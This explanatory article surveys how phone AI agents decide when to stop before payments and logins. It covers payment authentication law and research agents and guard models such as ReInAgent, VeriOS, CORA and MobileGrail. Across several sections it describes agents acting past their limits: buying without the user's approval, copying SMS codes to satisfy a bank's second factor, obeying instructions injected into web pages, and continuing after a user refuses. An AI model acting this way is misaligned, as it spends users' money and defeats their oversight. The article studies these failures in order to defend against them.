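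Few users are likely to see such a prompt. When Google (2018) announced the feature with Android 9, the Pixel 3 and 3 XL were the first phones to have it, and support was optional for other makers. A later change to Android's source code marked the feature as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. Johnson explains in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* that phone makers had to write and maintain their own display code for the secure environment, which was expensive, and that few app developers used the result. Johnson concedes that the usual alternative, a key tied to a fingerprint or screen lock, is less secure but more widespread.

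The Android developers then undid the change. *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as an "inadvertent partial deprecation", which doesn't contradict what Johnson wrote about cost and low use. Google's *ConfirmationPrompt* reference page, updated in February 2026, has no deprecation notice. It also doesn't list supported phones, so an app has to check each phone by calling `isSupported`.

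Even on a supported phone, the prompt may be unavailable while an accessibility service is running. Switching on an agent that works through accessibility could therefore disable the strongest confirmation on the phone. An app developer would need a fallback in any case, and on most phones it would be the fingerprint check.

### Payment rules in the EU and UK

Payment law can require a user step even if the coffee app's developer would prefer to omit it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules for strong customer authentication. The payment service, usually the user's bank, must check at least two independent proofs of different kinds: something the payer knows, has or is. A bank app that signs with a key on the phone after a fingerprint check provides the last two.

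For online payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank has to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and that payee. If the user approves €8 for the café and the agent then adds a €2 tip, the approval becomes invalid. The rule doesn't cover the rest of the order, so the approval remains valid if the agent sends the €8 coffee to the wrong address.

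The regulation also has exemptions, and several of them can apply to a coffee order. A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication total no more than €100, or if there have been no more than five of them. A bank that uses the €100 limit could let through about a dozen €8 coffee orders in a row if the user bought nothing else online.

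The payer can also add the café to a list of trusted payees at the bank. Creating or changing the list requires authentication, but later payments to the café may go through without it, and the article on trusted payees sets no maximum amount. For recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, the bank must authenticate the payer when the series is set up but may skip authentication for later payments. If the agent signs the user up for a paid delivery membership, the user may have to authenticate only at sign-up.

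Finally, a bank may skip authentication when its own analysis shows a low risk. This exemption applies only up to a set amount and only if the bank keeps its fraud rate low. The bank must also look for warning signs, including unusual behaviour by the payer and unusual information about the device or software. A bank that noticed automated taps could reasonably treat them as a warning sign and ask for a fingerprint. Banks don't have to use any of the exemptions, so two users making the same purchase may get different checks.

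The UK still links a payment's approval to its amount and payee, as *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, shows. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) changed one exemption from 19 March 2026, so that contactless payments qualify based on low risk instead of low value. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document* (2026) describes the exemption as covering payments at the point of sale, so it would apply to a customer tapping a card at the café's till but not to an order in the café's app.

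Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved the agreed text of the new EU rules on 22 April. The law firm Dudkowiak expected publication in the second half of 2026. The new regulation would then apply 21 months after it enters into force, which points to 2028. Until then, banks have to follow the 2018 regulation as amended.

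### India's second factor

India makes it harder to complete a small online purchase without authentication. Directions from the Reserve Bank of India (2025), which banks and other payment companies had to comply with by 1 April 2026, require at least two factors of authentication for every domestic digital payment unless an exemption applies. Unless the customer uses a physical card at the point of sale, at least one factor must produce proof that is unique to the transaction. Unlike the EU regulation, the directions don't explicitly require a link to the amount and payee.

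The exemptions include small contactless card payments, small offline payments, some prepaid products such as gift cards, and recurring payments after the first under India's e-mandate system. Small online card payments have no general exemption, and the directions repeal a 2016 circular that had relaxed the second-factor requirement for online card payments of up to 2,000 rupees through certain card-network systems. Even a coffee bought online with an ordinary Indian card should therefore need a second factor. If a customer loses money on a payment that didn't comply with the directions, the card issuer must refund the full loss, which gives banks a strong reason to comply.

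A second factor doesn't always force the agent to stop, though. The Reserve Bank of India notes that the country's payments industry has mainly used codes sent by SMS. It encourages newer methods, but its *RBI issues Directions on Framework on Authentication Mechanisms for Digital Payment Transactions* (2025) confirms that payment companies may keep using SMS codes. An agent that could open the user's messages might copy the code into the payment page, and the bank would record two factors even though the user did nothing.

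### A saved card and one tap

The checkout steps in the coffee errand depend on how the user has set up payment. The table covers the case where the user has already logged in and the agent taps the final button when it should have stopped.

| Payment method | What happens after the tap | Can the agent finish alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Pay with Face ID | The phone waits for a double-click of the side button and a face check | No |
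| Card, with approval in the bank's app | The bank's app waits for a fingerprint | No, unless the app also accepts a PIN or password that the agent knows |
| Card, with a code by SMS | The payment page waits for the code | Yes, if the agent can see the message |
| Saved card, with an exemption | The café receives the order and the money | Yes |

The last row describes the one-tap checkout that many people choose because it is quick. The user entered the card details months ago, the app has saved the login, and the bank considers €8 too small to check, so the agent can complete the purchase without a password, code or fingerprint. If the agent also accepted a larger cup and faster delivery, the bank would still allow the payment as long as the total qualified for an exemption.

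Usually, nothing stops an agent from changing the delivery address or messaging the driver either. Payment law doesn't cover these actions, and few apps require a fingerprint to send a text.

The agent can't tell in advance whether the bank will ask for authentication, because the bank decides after it receives the payment request. A button that led to a fingerprint check last week may complete the purchase immediately today. An agent that taps "pay" and relies on the bank to stop it will sometimes make purchases that the user hasn't approved. With a saved card, the agent has to recognise the final button and stop before tapping it.

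## Getting the agent to recognise when to stop

A developer can try to get the model to recognise that final button through instructions or training. Instructions in the prompt might tell the model to stop before any payment. In training, the model sees many screens where the right next action is to ask the user or hand over the phone, until it takes that action without being instructed to.

The model needs an action for stopping, such as `Take_over` in Open-AutoGLM, but it won't necessarily use it. *InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on phone tasks that required the user's help at some point. The best existing model asked correctly in only 5.8% of cases.

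### Why a model trained to finish tasks presses on

Many phone agents learn from recordings of people completing tasks, with each screenshot paired with the person's next tap. The person had no reason to stop and ask anyone, because it was their own task and phone. On a checkout page, the recorded action is therefore a tap on "pay". Ai and colleagues compared ten earlier phone datasets and benchmarks and found that none included examples of asking the user.

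Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a score, can strengthen the habit of guessing instead of stopping to ask. A common scoring rule gives 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model is 60% sure which address the coffee should go to. If it guesses, it scores 0.6 on average. If it stops to ask, and nobody in the training environment can answer, it scores 0, which is no better than sending the coffee to the wrong address.

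### Instructions in the prompt

ReInAgent, the phone agent that asks about missing cup sizes, relies on instructions alone. Jia and colleagues built it from three components that all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model with different prompts. The component that operates the screen can choose an action called HELP. Its prompt sets out a series of checks, roughly as follows:

1. If the next action would enter sensitive information, such as a phone number or password, choose HELP.
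2. If it involves a login, a verification, a payment, submitting an order or repeated failure, choose HELP.
3. If the screen conflicts with the user's request and the agent can't fix this by tapping or typing, choose HELP.
4. Otherwise, carry out the action.

Another component then decides whether to hand over control or ask the user a question, and it considers a takeover first. Suppose the coffee is over budget at checkout. If the request for help mentions payment, the user is given control of the screen but isn't asked about the budget. The agent won't overspend, but the user has to notice the price without being told.

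A developer can read rules like these, change them in an afternoon and use them with a model that another company hosts. But the model may not follow them, and long prompts can contain contradictions. In ReInAgent's prompt, order submissions go to the user, but decisions "must not include requests for user confirmation". Another prompt tells the component that reviews each action to assume that every HELP is valid, so the review won't catch a needless handoff.

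Jia and colleagues tested ReInAgent on takeaway orders, online shopping, flights and hotels in live apps. Given notes on how each app works, it completed 74 of 90 runs (82%), while Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 57% with the same notes. ReInAgent also detected 32 of 41 conflicts (78%) between the request and the screen, such as a price over the limit. Without the step that compares the request with the screen, it detected 56%.

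These results cover missing and conflicting information. Tasks of this kind normally end in a payment, but Jia and colleagues don't separately report how often ReInAgent chose HELP at a login or payment page, and those are the checks that matter most for a saved card.

### Training on screens that need the user

Ai and colleagues at Alibaba trained an agent to recognise when to stop. They collected 80,345 screenshots by having people explore apps on Huawei and Xiaomi phones. Annotators picked out 975 screens where an agent should turn to the user, and wrote a suitable task for each. GPT-4o drafted the agent's reasoning and its message to the user, and the annotators corrected both. In one example, the user wants to send 200 yuan to a family group on WeChat. The screen shows the right amount, but the agent should still ask, because sending money is risky.

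Most of the screens have little to do with money or secrets. The largest group, with 571 screens, covers pop-ups, advertisements and unclear requests. Another 145 screens cover logins and permissions, and only 52 cover payments, file deletions and some advertisements.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. In the supervised stage, it learned to reproduce the annotated reasoning and action. In the reinforcement stage, it produced four answers for each screen, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Each score was the sum of three parts: correct format, correct type of action and correct details. For a request to the user, the last part measured how closely the wording matched the annotators' version.

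The test consisted of 190 new instructions, half in Chinese and half in English, which the agent carried out on phones and an emulator.

| Training | Asked correctly | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65% | 2.65% |
| Supervised stage only | 27.9% | 2.15% |
| Reinforcement stage only | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Both stages | 52.6% | 7.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone barely helped, even though the score rewarded requests for help, probably because the untrained model almost never requests help. If none of its four answers is a request, training has none to reinforce. The supervised stage teaches the model to request help, but Ai and colleagues found that it then often did so when the user wanted it to carry on. Adding the reinforcement stage reduced these needless handoffs.

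About 200 people from stations, schools and shopping malls rated the agents out of 5. The fully trained model scored highest, at 2.25. The version with only supervised training got 1.45, and participants called its repeated requests redundant.

The agent gets much better at asking, but it still completes only about one task in 13. It is a very small model from August 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of what larger models can do. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had asked correctly, and its instructions defined failure as never asking, so an agent that asked at the right moment and at five wrong ones could pass.

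The test includes logins, money transfers and paid subscriptions, but Ai and colleagues give no results by category. The rate for payments could be much lower than the overall 52.6%.

### VeriOS: classify the screen, then ask

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent to say what kind of screen it sees before it acts. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO, divide screens into normal and untrustworthy. An untrustworthy screen has one of four problems: a fault such as a pop-up or lost connection, a sensitive action, missing information, or several plausible choices.

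The agent must act if the screen is normal, but choose ASK and put a question to the user if the screen is untrustworthy. After the user answers, the model receives the same screenshot with the question and answer, and chooses again without ASK as an option.

Each training example has two halves. In the first, the model sees the instruction and the screenshot, and must classify the screen and write a question. In the second, it also sees the question and answer, and must produce the action. Training worked best when the two halves of each example were used one after the other. When Wu and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model for a long stretch on one type of half before switching to the other, its accuracy in classifying screens was 47% rather than 80%. Training an agent only on tapping after teaching it to ask may therefore undo the earlier work.

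The dataset has 622 screenshots from phones, computers, websites and tablets, about 60% of them untrustworthy. The reported percentages imply a test set of 187, which would leave about 435 for training. Wu and colleagues compared their agent with 13 existing ones, of which Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best overall. The table shows how many screens that model got right, and how many a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got right before and after supervised training.

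| Kind of screen | Number in test | Qwen 72B, untrained | Qwen 32B, untrained | Qwen 32B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several choices | 42 | 7 | 4 | 19 |
| Missing information | 14 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Fault | 22 | 11 | 8 | 18 |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| Normal | 82 | 59 | 50 | 57 |
| All | 187 | 101 | 85 | 129 |

The training helped, and it didn't make the 32B model worse on normal screens. But these numbers appear to measure whether the agent's final action was correct, not whether it asked first. That would explain why the untrained models did so well on sensitive actions, since the correct tap after the user approves is usually the one the agent would have made anyway. An agent that never asks can therefore score highly on the screens where asking matters most.

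The comparison also seems to give the trained agent an advantage when information is missing. On normal screens, the untrained Qwen models' scores match exactly those that Wu and colleagues obtained in a trial without questions and answers. This suggests that the untrained models had to guess what the user wanted, while the trained agent had the user's answer.

Adding reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's reported total to 73.83%, which Wu and colleagues describe as nearly 20 points above the best existing agent. But that total is an unweighted average of the five category scores, whereas the totals for existing agents count every screen equally. If every screen is counted equally for the final model too, it scores about 70% and leads by about 16 points.

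Screen classification accuracy is a better measure of whether agents stop when they should. Existing agents correctly classified 47% to 61% of screens into the five kinds. Calling every screen normal would have scored 44%, so the weakest agent had learned almost nothing useful for this task. After supervised training, the 7B model reached 80% and the 32B model 75%. Accuracy still isn't quite the rate of correct stops, because an agent that mistakes a sensitive action for a choice between options is marked wrong but still asks the user.

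Wu and colleagues give location permission as an example of a sensitive action and don't report logins or payments separately. The 27 sensitive screens are spread across four kinds of device, so there can't have been many logins or payments on phones.

### What the ban on a second question costs

The ban on asking again keeps the agent from asking endlessly, and it does no harm if the agent asks "Which size?" and the user answers "small". But if the user answers "the usual", or asks what a large one costs, the agent has to act without knowing which size the user wants.

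The ban covers only one screen at a time, so the agent can ask again on the next one. That is probably soon enough for a cup size, but on a one-tap checkout the agent's next action may be the purchase itself. A developer could allow two or three questions per screen, or have the agent hand over the screen when an answer is unclear. Wu and colleagues didn't test their agent without the ban, so we don't know how often it would have asked again or how often it guessed wrongly.

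VeriOS also has no takeover. Users only answer questions and never have to operate the app, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage. This works for choosing between drinks, but at a login page the user would have to give the agent their password.

Training examples can teach an agent the difference between asking the user to confirm an action and handing over control. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a paper on computer agents, contains a prompt for rewriting an agent's unsafe reasoning to make it safe. The prompt has one pattern for actions that need the user's confirmation and another for captchas, two-factor codes and biometric checks, where the agent must ask the user to complete the step manually. It also includes a warning against handing over before the agent has checked the situation. A phone developer could use the same patterns, although evidence from computers doesn't show how well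 they would work on a phone.

### Searching for more sensitive screens

Only about one in 80 of the screenshots that Ai and colleagues collected were of screens where the agent needed the user, so exploring apps without a target is an inefficient way to gather examples. Nayak and colleagues search for such screens deliberately, using a method in which a language model called the explorer invents tasks.

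The published prompt, written for eBay, asks the explorer for one task at a time and a description of every step, including what the screen shows and whether the step is critical. Critical steps include those involving authentication, personal data, account management, purchases or access to location. Buying a phone and buying clothes count as the same task because they lead through the same screens, but changing the shipping preferences counts as a new one.

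A filter removes tasks whose wording is too similar to earlier ones. The agent that tries out the remaining tasks goes ahead with changes to sensitive data, so a developer would want to use a test account. After each round, the explorer is rewarded according to this formula:

reward = task novelty × (step novelty + category score)

Task novelty depends on how many similar tasks the explorer has already produced. For a group of n similar tasks, it is e^(−n), which is 0.14 for a group of two and 0.02 for four. Step novelty measures how much the steps differ from earlier ones and was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. The category score is 1 if none of the screens is critical and 2 if all are.

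This formula rewards the explorer only weakly for finding sensitive screens. The reward less than doubles when every screen is critical, but it grows about sevenfold when a task moves from a group of four similar tasks to a group of two. An unusual but harmless task can therefore easily earn a higher reward than a familiar one that ends in a payment.

Average task novelty was 0.02 to 0.03 in the first round of training and about 0.01 in the second. In the third, it started at 0.019 and fell to 0.003. The total reward dropped from around 0.01 to 0.00001 over the three rounds, and the share of screens that the explorer labelled as not critical rose. Perhaps few new sensitive tasks remained, but the explorer may also have shifted towards harmless ones, since the reward formula scores them almost as highly.

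The filter can also discard useful examples. Nayak and colleagues point out that it treats turning notifications on and turning them off as nearly the same task. It would probably also treat adding a payment card and removing one as similar, although a user might want to approve them differently.

The search covers logins and purchases, but the results don't include a count for either. Nayak and colleagues hope engineers will use the screens to teach agents to hand control back to the user. They haven't trained such an agent or measured how often one hands over.

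### Newer tests of asking on phones

Most recent phone tests that involve the user concentrate on clarifying questions. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately left out essential information in 22.4% of the 201 tasks in *MobileWorld*. In one, the user wants to email Kevin, but his address isn't in the phone's email or contacts app. The agent should use the `ask_user` action, and a language model playing the user then supplies the address. Most of the models that handled the whole task on their own succeeded in fewer than 10% of the tasks with missing information. These tasks don't test whether agents stop at logins or payments.

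*AmbiBench* (2026) also tests phone agents on unclear instructions. The overview of recent phone benchmarks in *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) mentions interaction between agent and user only for *MobileWorld*.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether an agent asks for consent and respects a refusal. Its emulated phone has 23 apps, including imitations of Chinese shopping and food delivery services. In 86 tasks, the request is vague, such as "order lunch for me today", and the agent has to work out the user's preferences from a record of past activity or by asking. In another 64, the user requests nothing. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the agent may order coffee, ask first or do nothing, and the right choice depends on that user's routine.

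Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, did best of the 11 models tested. It completed 94% of the easy tasks with clear instructions but only 44% of the vague ones. Chen and colleagues attributed two-thirds of its failures on the vague tasks to asking too little before acting. But asking more isn't enough. Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, asked about twice as many questions as Claude and completed fewer tasks.

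When the user had requested nothing, 60% of Sonnet's failures came from acting when it shouldn't have, and 20% from doing nothing when it should have acted. Another 5% came from continuing after the user had refused. Some models handled refusals much worse. A confirmation offers little protection if the agent may go ahead after the user says no, and even the model with the best score for stopping after a refusal, 83.3%, carried on in one case out of six.

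Neither *KnowU-Bench* nor *MobileWorld* gives the agent an action for handing over the screen, so neither can show whether the agent would leave a password or a payment to the user.

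## Adding a separate check on the agent's next action

Agents trained to ask the user still miss many of the screens where they should stop. A developer can add a guard, a separate model or rule that checks the agent's next action before it runs and can block it or send it to the user. The guard doesn't require changes to the agent's model, so it can also protect users when the developer can't retrain the agent.

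### Why a second model may judge better

The agent has to pick one action from everything on the screen, and its training mostly rewards finishing the task. The guard only has to decide whether to allow one proposed tap, and its developers can train it on examples of harmful and harmless taps.

The guard can also work from different information than the agent does. An agent that reads "send all orders to our new address" on a café's page may start treating this as part of its task. A guard that never receives the agent's reasoning won't inherit the mistake, although the text on the screen can still mislead it. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives its guard the user's original request separately and has it treat any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. At one fixed setting, 1.3% of the agent's proposed steps were harmful and got through, compared with 5.6% without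 this separation.

Having the same model check its own next action doesn't help much. Feng and colleagues had Z.ai's phone model review its own proposals on 150 tasks designed to lead to harm. Harmful actions made up 4.3% of steps with the review and 3.6% without it. The review can only remove actions, so the increase probably comes from differences between runs, but nothing suggests that the review made the agent safer.

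*SeerGuard* (2026) describes a guard that first screens the user's request for malicious intent, then predicts the result of each proposed action. The prediction could help with a button labelled "continue", where the danger is on the next screen.

Guards slow the agent down because they normally check every action, including harmless scrolling. A coffee order that takes 30 actions needs 30 checks. If the guard runs on a company's servers, the phone has to send every screen there, including messages and payment pages. If it runs on the phone, it uses memory and battery.

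### When an interruption is worth it

Suppose a guard knows the chance p that an action will have an unwanted result, the loss L if it does, and the cost c of interrupting the user. If the agent goes ahead, the user loses p × L on average. If the agent stops, the user pays c and avoids the loss, assuming they notice the problem. The agent should therefore stop if:

p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that an order has a 2% chance of going wrong, a mistake would lose the user $40, and an interruption costs them 50 cents in time and annoyance. The expected loss is 0.02 × $40 = $0.80, so stopping saves the user 30 cents on average.

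The guard lets an order through when it estimates p below c/L, which is 1.25% here. If the true chance is 2% but the guard estimates 1%, it calculates an expected loss of 40 cents and doesn't ask, which loses the user an average of 30 cents per order. The opposite error makes the guard stop needlessly, but costs the user only 10 cents. Telling 1% from 2% takes a lot of data, because the two rates differ by an average of only one bad order in 100.

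The size of the loss matters just as much. With the same 50-cent interruption, stopping is justified for an $8 coffee only if p is above 6.25%, but for a $400 flight it is justified if p is above 0.125%.

This way of weighing downsides goes back to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, about a Microsoft system called LookOut that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut could act, do nothing or ask the user. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that the choice gets harder when waiting can do harm. If an agent asks about a taxi and the user takes five minutes to reply, the taxi may be gone.

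The penalty c also varies between requests. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) measures how demanding each request is and how well the agent can justify it. It then subtracts this attention penalty from the task's reward, weighted by how much reward the user would give up to avoid being disturbed.

The simple rule applies to one action at a time, but an early mistake can spoil the steps after it. If the agent picks the wrong branch of a café, the user may have to redo the whole order. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model the time users spend confirming, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work. In their study of AI agents in general, 81% of participants preferred confirmations placed by this model to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

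### How CORA sets its threshold

The rule needs a probability, but a model's risk score usually isn't one. An action scored 0.9 doesn't necessarily go wrong 90% of the time. CORA avoids this problem by measuring how many harmful actions get through at each score.

Its guard, the Guardian, is Z.ai's 9-billion-parameter phone model with a small added component that outputs a score between 0 and 1. The Guardian's input is the user's request, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action. Feng and colleagues trained it on 1,588 examples, aiming for about half to be harmful, and gave harmful examples three times the weight of harmless ones. The agent takes the proposed action if the score is at or below a threshold.

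To set the threshold, they use conformal risk control, a statistical method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The developer first chooses a budget, such as 5%, and collects a calibration set of labelled steps that the Guardian hasn't trained on. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which:

(harmful steps let through + 1) / (calibration steps + 1) ≤ budget

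With 199 calibration steps and a 5% budget, the developer picks the highest threshold at which the guard lets through at most nine harmful steps. The added 1 counts the next, unseen action as a harmful one that the guard misses. Because of it, small budgets need large calibration sets. A 5% budget needs at least 19 steps, and a 0.1% budget at least 999.

To see why this works, suppose the developer could choose the threshold using all 200 cases, including the new step, so that harmful steps were let through in at most 5% of them. If the new step is like a random draw from the 200, it would have at most a 5% chance of being one of those harmful steps. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the developer sets it by assuming the worst about the new step, so the chance can't be higher.

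The "random draw" assumption, called exchangeability, means that the calibration steps and the new step could have come in any order without changing the statistics. The method also requires that raising the threshold never reduces harm, which is true here because a higher threshold only lets more actions through.

### What a 5% budget guarantees

The guarantee holds on average over both the random choice of calibration data and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so a developer with an unlucky calibration set could exceed the budget.

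Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own, but their formula counts harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If a guard blocked 80% of proposals, a 1% budget would allow 5% of the remaining actions to be harmful.

CORA's budget also counts every harmful step equally, whether it costs the user $8 or $400. The underlying method works for any loss with an upper limit, so a developer could bring the budget closer to p × L by counting dollars lost, up to a cap, instead of harmful steps.

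Exchangeability is doubtful on a real phone because apps change their layouts, each step in a task depends on the one before, and an attacker chooses screens likely to get past the guard. Feng and colleagues keep steps from the same task together when they divide their data, and can give more weight to apps the user opens often. They don't claim the exact guarantee still holds under these changes. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes a version of the method for data that break the assumption.

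The table shows the Guardian's results on 1,075 steps with a 5% budget. The calibration rule set the threshold at 0.952. The counts are inferred from the reported percentages.

| Threshold | Steps carried out | Harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 (85.77%) | 6 (0.56%) |
| 0.9 | 957 (89.02%) | 20 (1.86%) |
| 0.952 | 967 (89.95%) | 26 (2.42%) |

CORA stays well within its budget, but the budget is generous. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.952 lets the agent carry out 45 more actions, 20 of them harmful. If each interruption costs 50 cents, letting all 45 through is worthwhile only if the average harmful action costs the user less than about $1.13.

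Another of the paper's trials had a worse result at the same threshold, with 93.30% of steps carried out and 5.67% harmful, which is over budget. If both trials used the same 1,075 steps, the agent carried out 36 more actions in the second, and 35 of them were harmful. This may be because the second trial includes actions that the Guardian blocked and CORA later released. The guarantee doesn't cover those, since it applies only to actions that score at or below the threshold.

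### What CORA does with blocked actions

A second model, the Diagnostician, examines each blocked action. It writes a short reason, classifies the problem, and then ends the task, has the agent reconsider, or asks the user to confirm, which is the only handoff of the three. In one example, the agent is about to press a one-tap purchase button in an app store, and CORA asks the user first. When the user's request is harmful, such as a request to share someone's password document, CORA ends the task.

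The researchers' scoring doesn't always reward good handoffs. Under it, the agent should reconsider after its own mistakes and ask for confirmation only after prompt injection. The app store purchase counts as an agent mistake, so asking the user would be marked wrong.

In the main test, CORA had a "Goal Achievement Rate" of 79.8%, compared with 44.4% for Z.ai's agent without a guard. The appendix defines this rate as the share of steps carried out, not the share of tasks completed. On the same 150 harmful tasks, harmful actions that went ahead made up 4.37% of CORA's steps and 3.58% of the unguarded agent's, so the unguarded agent would also have met a 5% budget.

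These comparisons may not be reliable. Adding a keyword filter to the same agent supposedly raised its harm rate to 24.4%, although a filter can only block actions. For three of the systems, the share of harmful actions among executed steps is lower than the share among all steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

In the researchers' own benchmark, CORA sent only 0.42% of steps in harmless tasks to the Diagnostician. It detected 76% of the risky cases in MobileRisk, an outside benchmark, but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

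In 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, a general test of phone agents, the agent completed eight with CORA and six without it. This difference could easily be chance. The guard did not appear to reduce task completion, but a moderate reduction might not show up in a test this small.

CORA increased the average time per step from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds, and steps it blocked took 34.1 seconds. These times come from a server with eight A100 processors, so they don't show how fast CORA would run on a phone.

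### MobileGrail's two decisions

In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a guard small enough to run on the phone. It decides whether each proposed action is unsafe, meaning that the action would itself cause something the user hasn't authorised, and separately decides whether to block it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Daniel $30, and the agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp. Four steps later, it selects a different recipient in the payment app. Selecting a contact moves no money, so it is still safe, but the guard may block it because the recipient is wrong. If the guard doesn't intervene, the agent enters the amount and taps "Send", which opens a confirmation page. Tapping "Confirm" would move the money, so the guard must block that tap.

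Separating the decisions avoids a problem with existing training data. Zhang and colleagues found a MobileRisk task in which the step labelled risky was a one-second wait after the app opened. A guard trained to block such steps would learn that opening the app is dangerous.

The guard can't always identify which tap is final. In one version of Dropbox, "Delete link" opens a confirmation page, while "Share" shares the file immediately. MobileGrail's training therefore allows an "unsafe" verdict on a tap that looks final but isn't, as long as the user hasn't authorised the operation.

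The guard receives only the current screen and up to three earlier ones, so it also keeps a short written record. One part lists what the user authorised and details the agent has since found, such as Daniel's number. Another lists conflicts and unauthorised instructions from the screen, and a third lists completed operations, so the guard can detect if the agent is about to pay twice.

The researchers tested the guard on 35 pairs of nearly identical actions, where the user had authorised only one action in each pair. With the full record, the guard blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the other in 22 pairs, compared with only seven when the record's first two parts were removed.

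### Training and results

Zhang and colleagues built a test environment with 32 apps that record what each action changes, so a completed payment can be traced to the tap that caused it. They collected 21,605 steps, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a judgement, an explanation and an updated record for each. Two small models, with about 1.6 and 2 billion parameters, learned to reproduce these answers from much shorter instructions.

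Reinforcement learning then adjusted when the model steps in. The model earns 2 points for blocking the tap that commits a violation and loses 2 for allowing it. Before there is a good reason to step in, it earns 1 point for allowing an action and loses 1 for blocking it. In between, either choice earns 0. The model can also gain or lose a point for its verdict on whether the action is unsafe.

The researchers tested the guard on 210 harmful task recordings, each paired with a harmless version. The recordings contain 290 violations, mostly in apps that weren't in the training data.

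| Guard | Violations judged unsafe and blocked | Violations allowed | Harmless tasks blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B model before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail 2B, after learning from Gemini | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| MobileGrail 2B, after reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised the headline figure in the first column from 71.4% to 76.2%, but the number of violations that got through also rose slightly, from about 55 to 59. Both can rise because the headline figure only counts violations that the guard both judges "unsafe" and blocks, whereas the user only needs the block. The clearer benefit was in timing, as the share of violations where the guard stepped in too early fell from 11.0% to 5.2%.

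On a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip, a compressed version of the guard with short explanations took a median of 4.70 seconds per action and used 3.67 GiB of memory. Gemini took 5.11 seconds over the network. For a 30-action coffee order, the phone guard would add more than two minutes if it checked every action one after another. The phone version hadn't had reinforcement learning, so the 76.2% figure doesn't apply to it. It judged 71.4% of violations unsafe and blocked them, let 19.0% through, and blocked 14.3% of harmless tasks at least once.

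The researchers also used MobileGrail to guard a 27-billion-parameter agent during 110 tasks, many of which included attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack the guard interrupts can still count as partly successful. MobileGrail sends its objection to the agent, which can correct the mistake and continue without disturbing the user. It can also tell the agent to ask the user for confirmation.

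### Does asking for a coffee authorise the payment?

MobileGrail's instructions allow a payment that the user's request covers, "however consequential", so an action's sensitivity alone isn't enough reason to block it. A request to send Ella money up to a stated limit authorises a transfer to her within that limit, but "Do what Ella tells you" doesn't.

Google promises in *Task Assistance with Gemini* that the user always confirms the final step of a purchase, but it also warns that Gemini may place an order without confirmation. CORA is closer to Gemini here because, for tasks that test agent mistakes, the instructions for its automated judge list the final confirmation of a payment among the actions to block.

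The case for MobileGrail is strongest when the user has already made the decision. The request "order my usual latte to the office, up to $10" specifies the drink, the destination and a limit, and the guard can check all three. Asking again takes time, and frequent requests may teach the user to approve without looking. If the agent gets 2% of orders wrong and the guard misses a fifth of those, 0.4% of orders will still be wrong. Even with $40 at stake, the expected loss is 16 cents per order, which is less than the cost of interrupting the user if that is 50 cents.

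Gemini's approach makes more sense when the request leaves something open. "Reorder my last coffee" doesn't include a price, and the checkout page may be where the user first sees the delivery fee, tip and total. The user may also have information that the guard lacks, such as that a colleague has already bought the coffee. The 0.4% figure is based on the assumption that the guard misses the agent's mistakes about as often as it missed violations in the test, but an attack designed to fool both models could make them fail together. Even at 0.4%, the expected loss on a $400 flight is $1.60, so the agent should stop.

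A phone maker could both run a guard and hand control back to the user. MobileGrail can allow a payment without requiring the agent to make it, so the phone could run the guard throughout the task and still return the checkout page to the user. Logins would need their own rule in any case, because if the user asks the agent to log in and supplies the password, a guard that checks only authorisation would presumably let the agent type it.

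## Testing whether the agent stops when it should

A phone maker that has written its rules, trained the agent and perhaps added a guard still has to find out how often the whole system stops in the right place. It can do this by marking the steps where the agent should hand back control, running the agent and counting the mistakes.

### Labelling the steps

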